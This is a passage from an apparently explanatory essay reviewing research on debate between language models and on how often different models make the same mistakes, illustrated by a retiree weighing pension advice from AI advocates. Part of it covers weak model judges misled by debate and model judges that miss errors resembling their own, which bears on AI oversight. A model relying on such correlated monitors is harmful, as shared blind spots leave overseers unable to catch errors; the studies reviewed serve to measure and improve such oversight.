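| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
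| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's arithmetic accuracy compared with a single attempt. But Qwen did even better after reading about unrelated problems, so the benefit came from trying again. Revising alone beat reading peers' answers in every comparison, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

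Copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5 per cent of the time. The most common answer is often right, so this is not always a mistake. On the academic questions, copies of Qwen abandoned 12.9 per cent of their correct answers after reading the other copies' responses and corrected 18.9 per cent of their wrong ones. These two effects cancel out if about 60 per cent of answers are correct to begin with, because there are then more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

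The teams lost more correct answers when they voted. In Ministral's arithmetic debates, at least one copy ended with the correct answer in 53 per cent of cases, but the team chose it in only 20.7 per cent. Conformity was also common in small groups. In arithmetic, copies of Qwen that read only two peers' responses followed the most common answer 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for those that read nine.

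These results support assigning each advocate a side. An advocate told to defend the lump sum has to keep defending it, so the user still sees that case even if the other advocate's arguments are stronger. She also reads the arguments herself instead of just getting the result of a vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusions to teams without roles and to models of this size, which are much smaller than those behind the leading commercial apps.

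### New evidence or a different threshold

Ji's panel of a sceptic, a defender and a domain expert used a larger model, but its members were still peers. They read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts before a fixed rule combined their votes.

Ji distinguishes two ways such a discussion can change a verdict. In evidence expansion, a later round brings in a new fact or an independent inference. In recalibration, the panel reads the same evidence but changes its threshold for accepting a claim. In the pension debate, an advocate who tells the retiree about the health cover expands her evidence, while one who persuades her to worry more about outliving her savings changes how she weighs what she already knows. Both can be useful, but only the first gives her information she was missing.

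Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single model's on VitaminC, which uses Wikipedia passages with subtle edits, to 4.4 points below it on SciFact, which uses scientific claims. Two gains and one loss were statistically reliable, and the other three differences could have been due to chance.

The comparison has a serious flaw, which Ji acknowledges. The panel used GPT-5.5 Chat, but the single model was GPT-5 mini, so the difference between the models may explain the results just as well as the debate does. When Ji used a reasoning model as the reference instead, the 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3 points. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate either. Its reported differences don't match the main panel's accuracy minus the new reference's, so the panel may have changed too.

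Evidence from within the panel avoids this problem. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median of about 61,000 measurements was 0.068, which suggests that the typical second-round argument repeated what the panel had already discussed. The low median does not rule out useful additions, because a short but decisive fact might hardly register on this scale.

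The results of the search for better role instructions also support recalibration as the explanation. The best rewrite of the sceptic's role, described earlier, corrected seven test items and made none worse. The panel had previously declined to give a verdict on each of the seven. It had the same text as before but was more willing to decide, and it gave the right verdict each time.

The 49 items that the panel got wrong under every wording are harder to interpret, and they are not a count of facts the model lacked. In 40 of them, the panel rejected a claim that the text supported. A more lenient rule might have corrected some of these errors, but it would also have accepted more unsupported claims.

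### Debates in which both sides are wrong

In a report posted in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had debaters argue before a judge, which is closer to the retiree's situation, but did not assign them sides. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program for the same task, then defended it over two rounds. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, judged the programs and could accept both, one or neither. The benchmark's automatic tests determined which programs were correct.

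The judge accepted 30 per cent of the incorrect programs when it saw only the programs, and 90 per cent after a debate. In this version of consultancy, each copy defended its own program without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge accepted 39 per cent of the incorrect programs. Where both programs were wrong, the judge was right 62 per cent of the time after consultancy and 11 per cent after debate. Such cases were a minority, since both programs were correct in 82 per cent of rounds.

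Elasky and Nakasako think the exchange itself misled the judge, which saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. With consultancy there was no contest, and the judge kept more of its initial doubt. Debate changed 21 per cent of the verdicts the judge had reached from the programs alone, and 76 per cent of those changes were for the worse.

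The mechanism may be slightly different. If the 90 per cent is a share of programs, the judge must often have accepted both wrong programs, because accepting only one from each pair would give about 50 per cent. This would fit Elasky and Nakasako's preliminary finding that judges tend to call both sides correct.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cast doubt on the 90 per cent figure in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attributing it to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so the series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the automatic test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked everyone wrong. In cases like this, a judge that became more willing to accept the programs was in fact becoming more accurate.

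Faulty tests may not fully explain debate's poor results. The benchmark described in the February report had already been partly repaired. Debate also did significantly worse than consultancy in six of the report's eight comparisons in which the judge saw two solutions. At least two of those six involved ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which an answer either matches the target grid or doesn't. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but judges did worse after some debates.

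The retiree is most at risk when neither assigned answer is right, for example if her best choice is to take part of the pension in cash. When two advocates rebut each other, it looks as though one of them must be right. An explicit option to reject both answers is not enough, since GPT-5-nano had one and seldom used it.

The later experiments by Elasky and colleagues show that debate between copies of a model can also help the judge. One copy proposed an answer, another copy acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate made the judge better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than after consultancy. Adding rebuttals made almost no difference because the benefit came from the critic's first message.

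A copy of a model can catch a mistake it might have made itself, because recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. The models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the tasks alone, but as critics they correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of answers. Part of this difference is automatic, since a critic that approved every answer would be right about all the correct ones.

In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge also did less of its own checking. With one pair of OpenAI's open models, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. A person may also check less, trusting the second advocate to have caught anything important.

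When critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections. In one mathematics problem about sharing sweets among 25 students, a copy of Qwen3.5 answered 300, which did not match the official answer. Its critic, another copy of the same model, called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. An advocate assigned to the other side would have had to object to something, but if it also accepted the derivation, it might have attacked a correct step.

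### Drawing disagreement from one model

Persona prompts are the easiest way to make two copies of a model differ. Ji measured how often the three roles in the panel were wrong about the same items, which shows how much difference the prompts made. The measure is a correlation, φ, which is 1 if two roles are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Sceptic and defender | Sceptic and expert | Defender and expert |
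|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| HaluEval | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
| RAGTruth | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| SciFact | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| VitaminC | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| WiCE | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |
| All six together | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 |

Suppose two roles are each wrong on 20 per cent of items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4 per cent. With the overall correlation between the defender and the expert, both would be wrong on nearly 18 per cent, so the second role would add very little. With the correlation between the sceptic and the defender, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent.

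The sceptic therefore brought some real disagreement, especially on WiCE and SciFact. The very high correlations on Composed mean less than they seem to, because copies in every role rejected almost every claim there. Some of the correlation elsewhere may come from the copies reading one another's arguments during the discussion.

A sceptic may be more useful to the retiree than it was to Ji's panel, because she would read its objections herself, while on the panel the defender and the expert could outvote it. Ji's experiment also scored only verdicts, so it does not show whether the roles raised different considerations. Telling a copy to act as a pensions lawyer might lead it to mention survivors' benefits if information about these was already in the model, but no role can supply a fact the model never had. Prompts that ask directly for varied arguments also aim to bring out information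 the model already has.

Ji's comparison of seven rewritten prompts gives another reason for caution. With the best prompt, the model solved every test item that it solved with any of the others, so combining different wordings would have added nothing on those items.

Kim and Torr instead change the model's internal activations. Their method, Mixture of Latent Concept Experts (MoLaCE), starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in slant, such as a request for evidence that MSG is harmful and a request for evidence against that claim. They record the model's activations for each prompt, take the difference between the two prompts in each pair, and average these differences to get a direction that corresponds to the slant. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes pushes its answer toward one side or the other.

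MoLaCE applies this push at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, and blends the seven resulting predictions for each next token. Their weights depend on how closely the user's prompt matches the slant direction. The model needs no further training.

In a test with Llama, each of the seven strengths on its own answered between 17 and 38 per cent of questions correctly, and the unmodified model answered about 35 per cent correctly. For roughly 70 per cent of the questions, at least one of the seven strengths gave the right answer. This is good evidence that one set of weights can contain correct answers that the model's usual reply leaves out. However, the 70 per cent figure overstates how well the method works, because seven attempts give more chances to be right by luck, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which attempt succeeded.

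The blend does not depend on knowing the answer, and it often worked well. Kim and Torr asked the questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common false beliefs, in one neutral wording and two slanted ones. Mistral answered 29.9 per cent of them correctly under all three wordings. This share fell to 12.1 per cent when four copies debated as peers, and rose to 59.1 per cent with MoLaCE. For Llama, the figures were 4.4, 2.0 and 23.0 per cent. The method was less reliable on MMLU, where it lowered Llama's score on the same measure from 59.0 to 49.9 per cent.

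Peer debate also lowered Mistral's and Llama's accuracy on the neutral TruthfulQA questions, though it had slightly raised the accuracy of earlier versions of both in Estornell and Liu's tests. The results are not directly comparable, because Kim and Torr used fewer copies and two rounds instead of ten. Such details evidently affect how much a model gains or loses by debating itself.

MoLaCE produces a better single answer, not two opposed advocates. When Kim and Torr combined it with debate, every copy used the same blend, and the copies differed only through random sampling and what they read from one another. They mention that copies could use different strengths but did not test this. Two advocates pushed in opposite directions might expose a false belief such as the tax rule, provided the training data also contained the repeal. The retiree could not set this up in a commercial app because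 it requires access to the model's activations. The direction concerns whether a claim is true, so it would not lead either advocate to ask what she needs the money for.

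## How far different models fail independently

A second advocate from another company can correct the first only where the two do not make the same mistake. Two models fail independently if one model's failure on an item gives no information about whether the other fails on it too:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

One model played all of Ji's roles, so they were far from independent in this sense. Models from different companies are closer to independent, but they still make many of the same mistakes.

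### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest way to compare two models, counting how often they give the same answer, is a poor measure because accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance. Two models that are each right half the time will agree on at least 25 per cent. Rising agreement between models may therefore mean only that both have become more accurate.

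One better measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A much higher rate suggests a shared error. But the measure doesn't show how many questions both models get wrong, and even a pair that always matches could have very few joint errors.

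Goel and colleagues propose a measure that uses all the questions, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. If the models give the right option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, it is

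a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and higher values, up to 1, mean their mistakes are more alike. If a company hides its model's probabilities, the chosen answer counts as having probability 1.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer on 80 per cent. Chance agreement is 65.3 per cent, so CAPA is 0.42. Two other models each answer 90 per cent correctly and give the same answer on 85 per cent. Their chance agreement is 81.3 per cent, so CAPA is 0.20. The second pair's mistakes have less in common, even though the two models agree more often.

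The effective number of votes is more useful for a panel. It starts from φ, the correlation of errors that Ji measured between roles. If k models have a mean correlation of φ̄, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of their random error by k. Averaging correlated estimates reduces the variance less. The formula gives the number of independent estimates that would reduce it by the same amount. Two advocates count as 2 independent estimates if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.33 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they always fail together. For the retiree, this number is mainly a measure of how much the second advocate repeats the first.

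### The chance of a joint miss

The same kind of correlation determines how often both advocates leave out a point. If each misses a given consideration with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

This is the standard definition of the correlation rearranged. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, uses the same definition to predict when combining two models' votes will help. With m = 0.3, as in the pension example, the results are:

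| Correlation of misses | Both advocates miss the point | Expected adversarial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.39 | 17% | 83% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The middle row takes its correlation from an experiment in which models labelled pairs of sentences. The row is only an illustration, because omissions in a debate may be more or less correlated than labelling errors. Under the formula, the benefit of a second advocate falls in proportion to the correlation, so at 0.39 the second advocate adds 61 per cent of the coverage that an independent one would add.

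When one advocate is better than the other, the correlation between their misses can look low even though the weaker one catches nothing the better one misses. Suppose the better advocate misses 10 per cent of considerations and the weaker one misses 30 per cent, including all of those the better one misses. This is the largest overlap possible at those miss rates, yet the correlation is only 0.51. Ali therefore divides the correlation by the highest value that the two models' accuracies allow, which gives 1 in this example.

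### Large comparisons of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350 models and uses results from two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

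Having the same maker explained little of this. After controlling for accuracy and other known features, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, were estimated to match about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A user who wants two good advocates would naturally choose the best model from each of two companies, but those may be the models whose mistakes are most alike.

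Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates the models' shared mistakes, because whenever a human rating was too high or too low, all the models appeared to err in the same direction.

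Goel and colleagues found a similar effect of accuracy using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that a company deriving one of its models from another would not affect the result. On two broad sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This would fit with post-training making models more alike, but the researchers call their analysis of causes preliminary.

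A judge that is also a model may share the error. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent against 51). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including unrelated ones, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A third model reading the pension debate might therefore find nothing wrong with the repealed tax rule.

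### Nine models and two votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Two models were equivalent to 1.45 on average. If the correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6.

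All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while Kohli's simulation of independent voters predicted fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

The panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94.

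As on the leaderboards, whether two models came from the same company made little difference. The correlation was 0.437 between the panel's two OpenAI models and 0.435 between its two Meta models, compared with a mean of 0.389 for models from different families. Across all pairs, correlations ranged from 0.603 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. If omissions followed the same pattern, two advocates that each miss 30 per cent of considerations would both miss 22 per cent with the first pairing and 12 per cent with the second. Both pairings combine models from different companies, so a user who knows only that her advocates come from different providers can't tell whether their correlation is high or low.

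Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of items and estimated a human figure for each:

| Set of items | Models' mean correlation | Votes from nine models | Votes from ten simulated people | Correlation implied for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 5.79 | 0.08 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 4.78 | 0.12 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 4.03 | 0.16 |

The human panels in the table are simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of human answers and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable people, so no simulated voter represents one person answering the whole set. The last column comes from inverting the formula for effective votes with k = 10, which removes the small advantage of having ten voters instead of nine.

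These figures also favour people because the correct label is whatever most people chose. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the right answer, and every model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong. The simulated people can never be wrong together in this way. People may well be more independent than models, but the gap in the table is probably too large.

### Programs that fail together

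Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds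 of fault, particularly in geometric calculations.

These programmers worked separately, yet they made the same mistakes. They had similar educations and had all read the same specification. The retiree's advocates likewise all read the same question, and its wording can lead them to the same mistakes.

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding tools from several companies and asked them to write in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

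Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle containing the points, which has the longest side as its diameter. Among pairs of faulty programs written by different tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Another 50 pairs had no positive correlation. Two programs therefore tended either to share the mistake completely or to have unrelated ones, and an average correlation would describe neither group well.

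Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removes a fault unless at least two of the three programs share it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used many more tasks, with twelve models writing programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more than that on ordinary inputs, and 72 per cent did on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allows.

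They also found that groups of three programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that voting would have given if the programs had failed independently, while groups from a single model achieved 27 per cent. Varying the style of the prompt made little difference, which fits Ji's experience of rewriting roles. The best pairing of models was no more reliable than the best single model.

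In the programs Nogueira and colleagues studied, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, which failed alike. This seems to contradict the leaderboard studies, but both findings may be right because they compare different things. Nogueira and colleagues looked at programs that were partly wrong and asked whether they broke on the same inputs to one problem. Weak models often made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, while the strongest models produced none. The leaderboard studies compare final answers across thousands of questions, including difficult ones that strong models still get wrong. It is therefore too early to say that better models always fail more alike.

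Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures can have the same cause. In one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had relied on overall totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. A correlation calculated from the test results alone would have made these programs look more independent than they were. The pension advocates could also make different mistakes for the same reason. One might overestimate investment returns and the other life expectancy. The retiree would see two unrelated mistakes, though both come from judging her choice only by how much money she would receive on average.

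### Difficulty, age and checkable answers

Some questions are hard for every model, so even models with nothing in common can make correlated errors. Suppose half of a set of questions are easy, with each model wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 50 per cent of the time. Within each half, the models fail independently. Overall, each model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, and both are wrong on 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent across the whole set. That gives a correlation of 0.19 without any shared training.

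Faulty answer keys, like the one for the series of dates in Elasky and colleagues' benchmark, also make models seem to share more mistakes than they do, because they mark two models' right answers as the same mistake.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the correlation in these studies. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that were about equally hard for people, judged by how much people disagreed. This left a mean correlation of 0.06, far below the actual 0.391. But some sentences may be easy for people and hard for every model, which this method would not capture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* says that its measure does not account for difficulty.

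The retiree's best remedy depends on why both models are wrong. An advocate with different training or sources could correct a mistake that both learned from the same web pages, such as the one about the tax rule. If the question is hard, a third model may also fail, and she would do better to find a document or a person with the answer.

Many of these results also come from models that companies have since replaced. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest commercial models, partly because of cost. Ali's experiments provide a partial check because they used ten models with publicly available weights, several of them from 2026. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.71. This range is not directly comparable with Kohli's because Ali took each model's most common answer from 24 attempts, which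 removes many random slips and may raise the correlation.

Ali's figures also allow an estimate of how often one newer model could correct another. The two most accurate models were Google's Gemma-4-31B, right on 69.0 per cent of questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, right on 67.9 per cent. When Gemma was wrong, Qwen was right only about 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 68 per cent if their errors had been independent. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the 23 per cent figure may not apply to the advocates users find in apps.

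Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and most of the questions were multiple choice. With few options, two wrong models are more likely to give the same answer, so the measures correct for chance. In free text, models can be wrong in far more ways. Ali also included 98 questions about digital break-ins, which the models investigated with software tools and answered in their own words. The adjusted correlation on these questions ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. At 1.00, the weaker model got nothing right that the stronger one got wrong. Even these questions had correct answers, though. If an advocate never mentions the health cover, it has not given a wrong answer, so none of these measures would count the omission.

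## Which arguments language models leave out

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the advocates should have said. Researchers usually build it from arguments people have made about the same question, then check how many of those the models also made. The human arguments stand in for R, the set of relevant considerations in the formula for adversarial coverage.

### Coverage and validity

Let H be the set of distinct arguments that people made about a question, and M the set that models made. Two measures compare them:

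coverage = share of H that at least one argument in M matches

validity = share of M that a reasonable person could defend

The variety of a model's answers doesn't by itself show how well they represent people's views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that varied answers may include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support, and that a narrow set of answers may be quite appropriate where people largely agree.

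Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, illustrate coverage and validity with a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They count a model's answer as valid if it matches at least one human answer closely in meaning. Suppose four people are asked about a rope and suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers match three of the four human ones, so coverage is 75 per cent. Two of its three answers match a human one, so validity is 67 per cent.

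In the real test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, sampled with little randomness, gave sensible answers but kept repeating them, reaching 99.6 per cent validity and 9.5 per cent coverage. More randomness raised coverage to 37.2 per cent and lowered validity to 94.7 per cent. An advocate judged on validity alone could do well by making one safe point. If only coverage counted, it could list every consideration it could think of, true or false, and the retiree would have to work out which were true.

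Resemblance to a human answer is a weak test of whether an argument is valid, since people make bad arguments and a model may make a good one that nobody in the sample thought of. Coverage has a similar weakness, because a consideration the model leaves out isn't counted as missing if nobody in the sample raised it.

### One question, five models, one argument

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by language models and people on public debates. Their main source was Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. They used 195 debates with 1,039 human essays, and put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. For each debate, each model wrote as many separate essays as there were human writers.

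A smaller Gemini model extracted the main argument and supporting reasons from every essay, then judged whether pairs of arguments from the same debate were substantially the same. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments, and the model's labels matched each researcher's on 93.

Kim and colleagues call an argument unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so they calculate the share of unique arguments to expect in a random sample of m arguments from a group of n:

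U_m = (1/n) × Σᵢ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an argument in a group of five has one match, and m is three, the chance that the sample leaves out that match is 3/6, or one half.

Among the human writers, 65.3 per cent of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent among the five models. In forums from the magazine Boston Review, where replies run to about 1,150 words, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent. In the newspaper debates, 77 per cent of the models' arguments matched something a human writer had said.

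Kim and colleagues chose one argument to represent each model in each debate, so the 3.4 per cent figure shows how rarely those representative arguments differed across the five models. It doesn't capture variation among each model's own essays, so a user who drew one essay at random from each model might see more variety.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows how many of the nine human writers made each argument, how many of the five models gave it as their representative answer, and how many produced it when asked for varied essays.

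| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, question only (of 5) | Models, asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep essential hygiene but give up the pursuit of total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change and advertising created the obsession | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cultures define hygiene differently and misunderstand one another | 1 | 0 | 1 |
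| Rigid control is futile, and peace comes from accepting life's mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The obsession with sterility is a barrier to human connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models began with the same compromise. Three of the human arguments they rarely made, even on request, would shift the debate from how much people should clean to what cleaning means to them. The advocates in the pension case similarly keep the debate to one question, how to get the most money.

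Models also miss practical options. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of four human writers proposed higher entrance fees, which would reduce crowds and pay for overdue maintenance. Each of the five models wrote essays for restricting access through reservations and essays for relying on mitigation and funding instead, but none proposed higher fees.

### Reasons for a fixed side

An advocate assigned to the monthly pension has to say that the monthly pension is better, so the retiree can learn something new only from the reasons it gives. Repetition in models' supporting reasons therefore matters more to her than repetition in their main arguments.

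Kim and colleagues studied this in 16 newspaper debates where at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. In another condition, fairly close to assigning a side, they gave each model a human writer's main argument, a short anonymous biography and a description of the writer's tone, and asked for an essay from that perspective.

| Essays compared | Unique reasons | Unique if only equivalent reasons count as a match |
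|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, question only | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Five models, all given the same writer's position | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, given different writers' positions | 18.4% | 72.7% |

When all five models argued the same writer's position, only 6.8 per cent of their reasons were unique. Changing the assigned writer produced more variety than changing the model. If this holds for the pension, the advocate for the monthly payments would give the retiree much the same reasons whichever company built the model.

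The last column shows how much the results depend on the definition of a match. When all five models argued one writer's position, about 44 per cent of their reasons had an equivalent in another model's essay. About half matched another reason only in its core idea and differed in detail. Such details can matter a great deal to a user, so the 6.8 per cent figure may overstate the harmful repetition. The gap between people and models remains large under either definition. Agreement was also unusually high in the 16 debates. A less strict selection from Boston Review gave 42.2 per cent for people and 16.3 per cent for models.

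Uniqueness measures whether models repeat one another, but not how many human reasons they miss. On the looser definition of a match, each model's essays contained only 37 to 44 per cent of the reasons a typical person gave for the same conclusion, even though each model averaged about four essays per debate. Giving the model that person's position, or another writer's from the same group, raised the share to between 44 and 47 per cent. All five models were within a few percentage points of one another.

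People and models also tended to give different kinds of reasons. Human writers more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy as evidence of inadequate flood protection, or proposed a specific measure, such as complex passwords and frequent software patches. Models more often cited unnamed research or wrote about broad principles. The retiree needs a particular fact of the kind models cited less often, namely that her former employer's plan covers only people who draw a monthly pension.

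One result from the study supports using debate. In 26 yes-or-no debates, Kim and colleagues compared essays that strongly supported a proposal with essays that strongly opposed it. Between models' essays, 60 to 66 per cent of reasons matched when the essays took the same side, compared with 12.7 per cent when they took opposite sides. Assigning opposite sides therefore changes most of the reasons models give, so a user who reads an essay from each side gets many more distinct reasons than one who reads two essays for the same side.

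The corresponding figure for people on opposite sides was 6.5 per cent. Opposed essays by models shared about twice as many premises, which would suggest shared framing, but the difference nearly disappears if only equivalent reasons count. Overlap also does not measure omissions. The pension advocates could give entirely different reasons and still both leave out the health cover.

### Asking for variety and pooling the answers

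A user might ask a model for more arguments. Kim and colleagues asked each model to write several essays in one response, one for each human writer in the debate, and to vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's set rose, ranging from 45 per cent for GPT to 82 per cent for Gemini.

Coverage rose much less than this variety might suggest. A single model recovered between 50 per cent (Claude) and 55 per cent (Gemini) of the distinct human arguments, even though Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones. Depending on the model, 40 to 52 per cent of the main arguments written on request matched no human argument. Some of these may be good points that the invited writers missed and others may be padding, but the study did not measure how many were of each kind.

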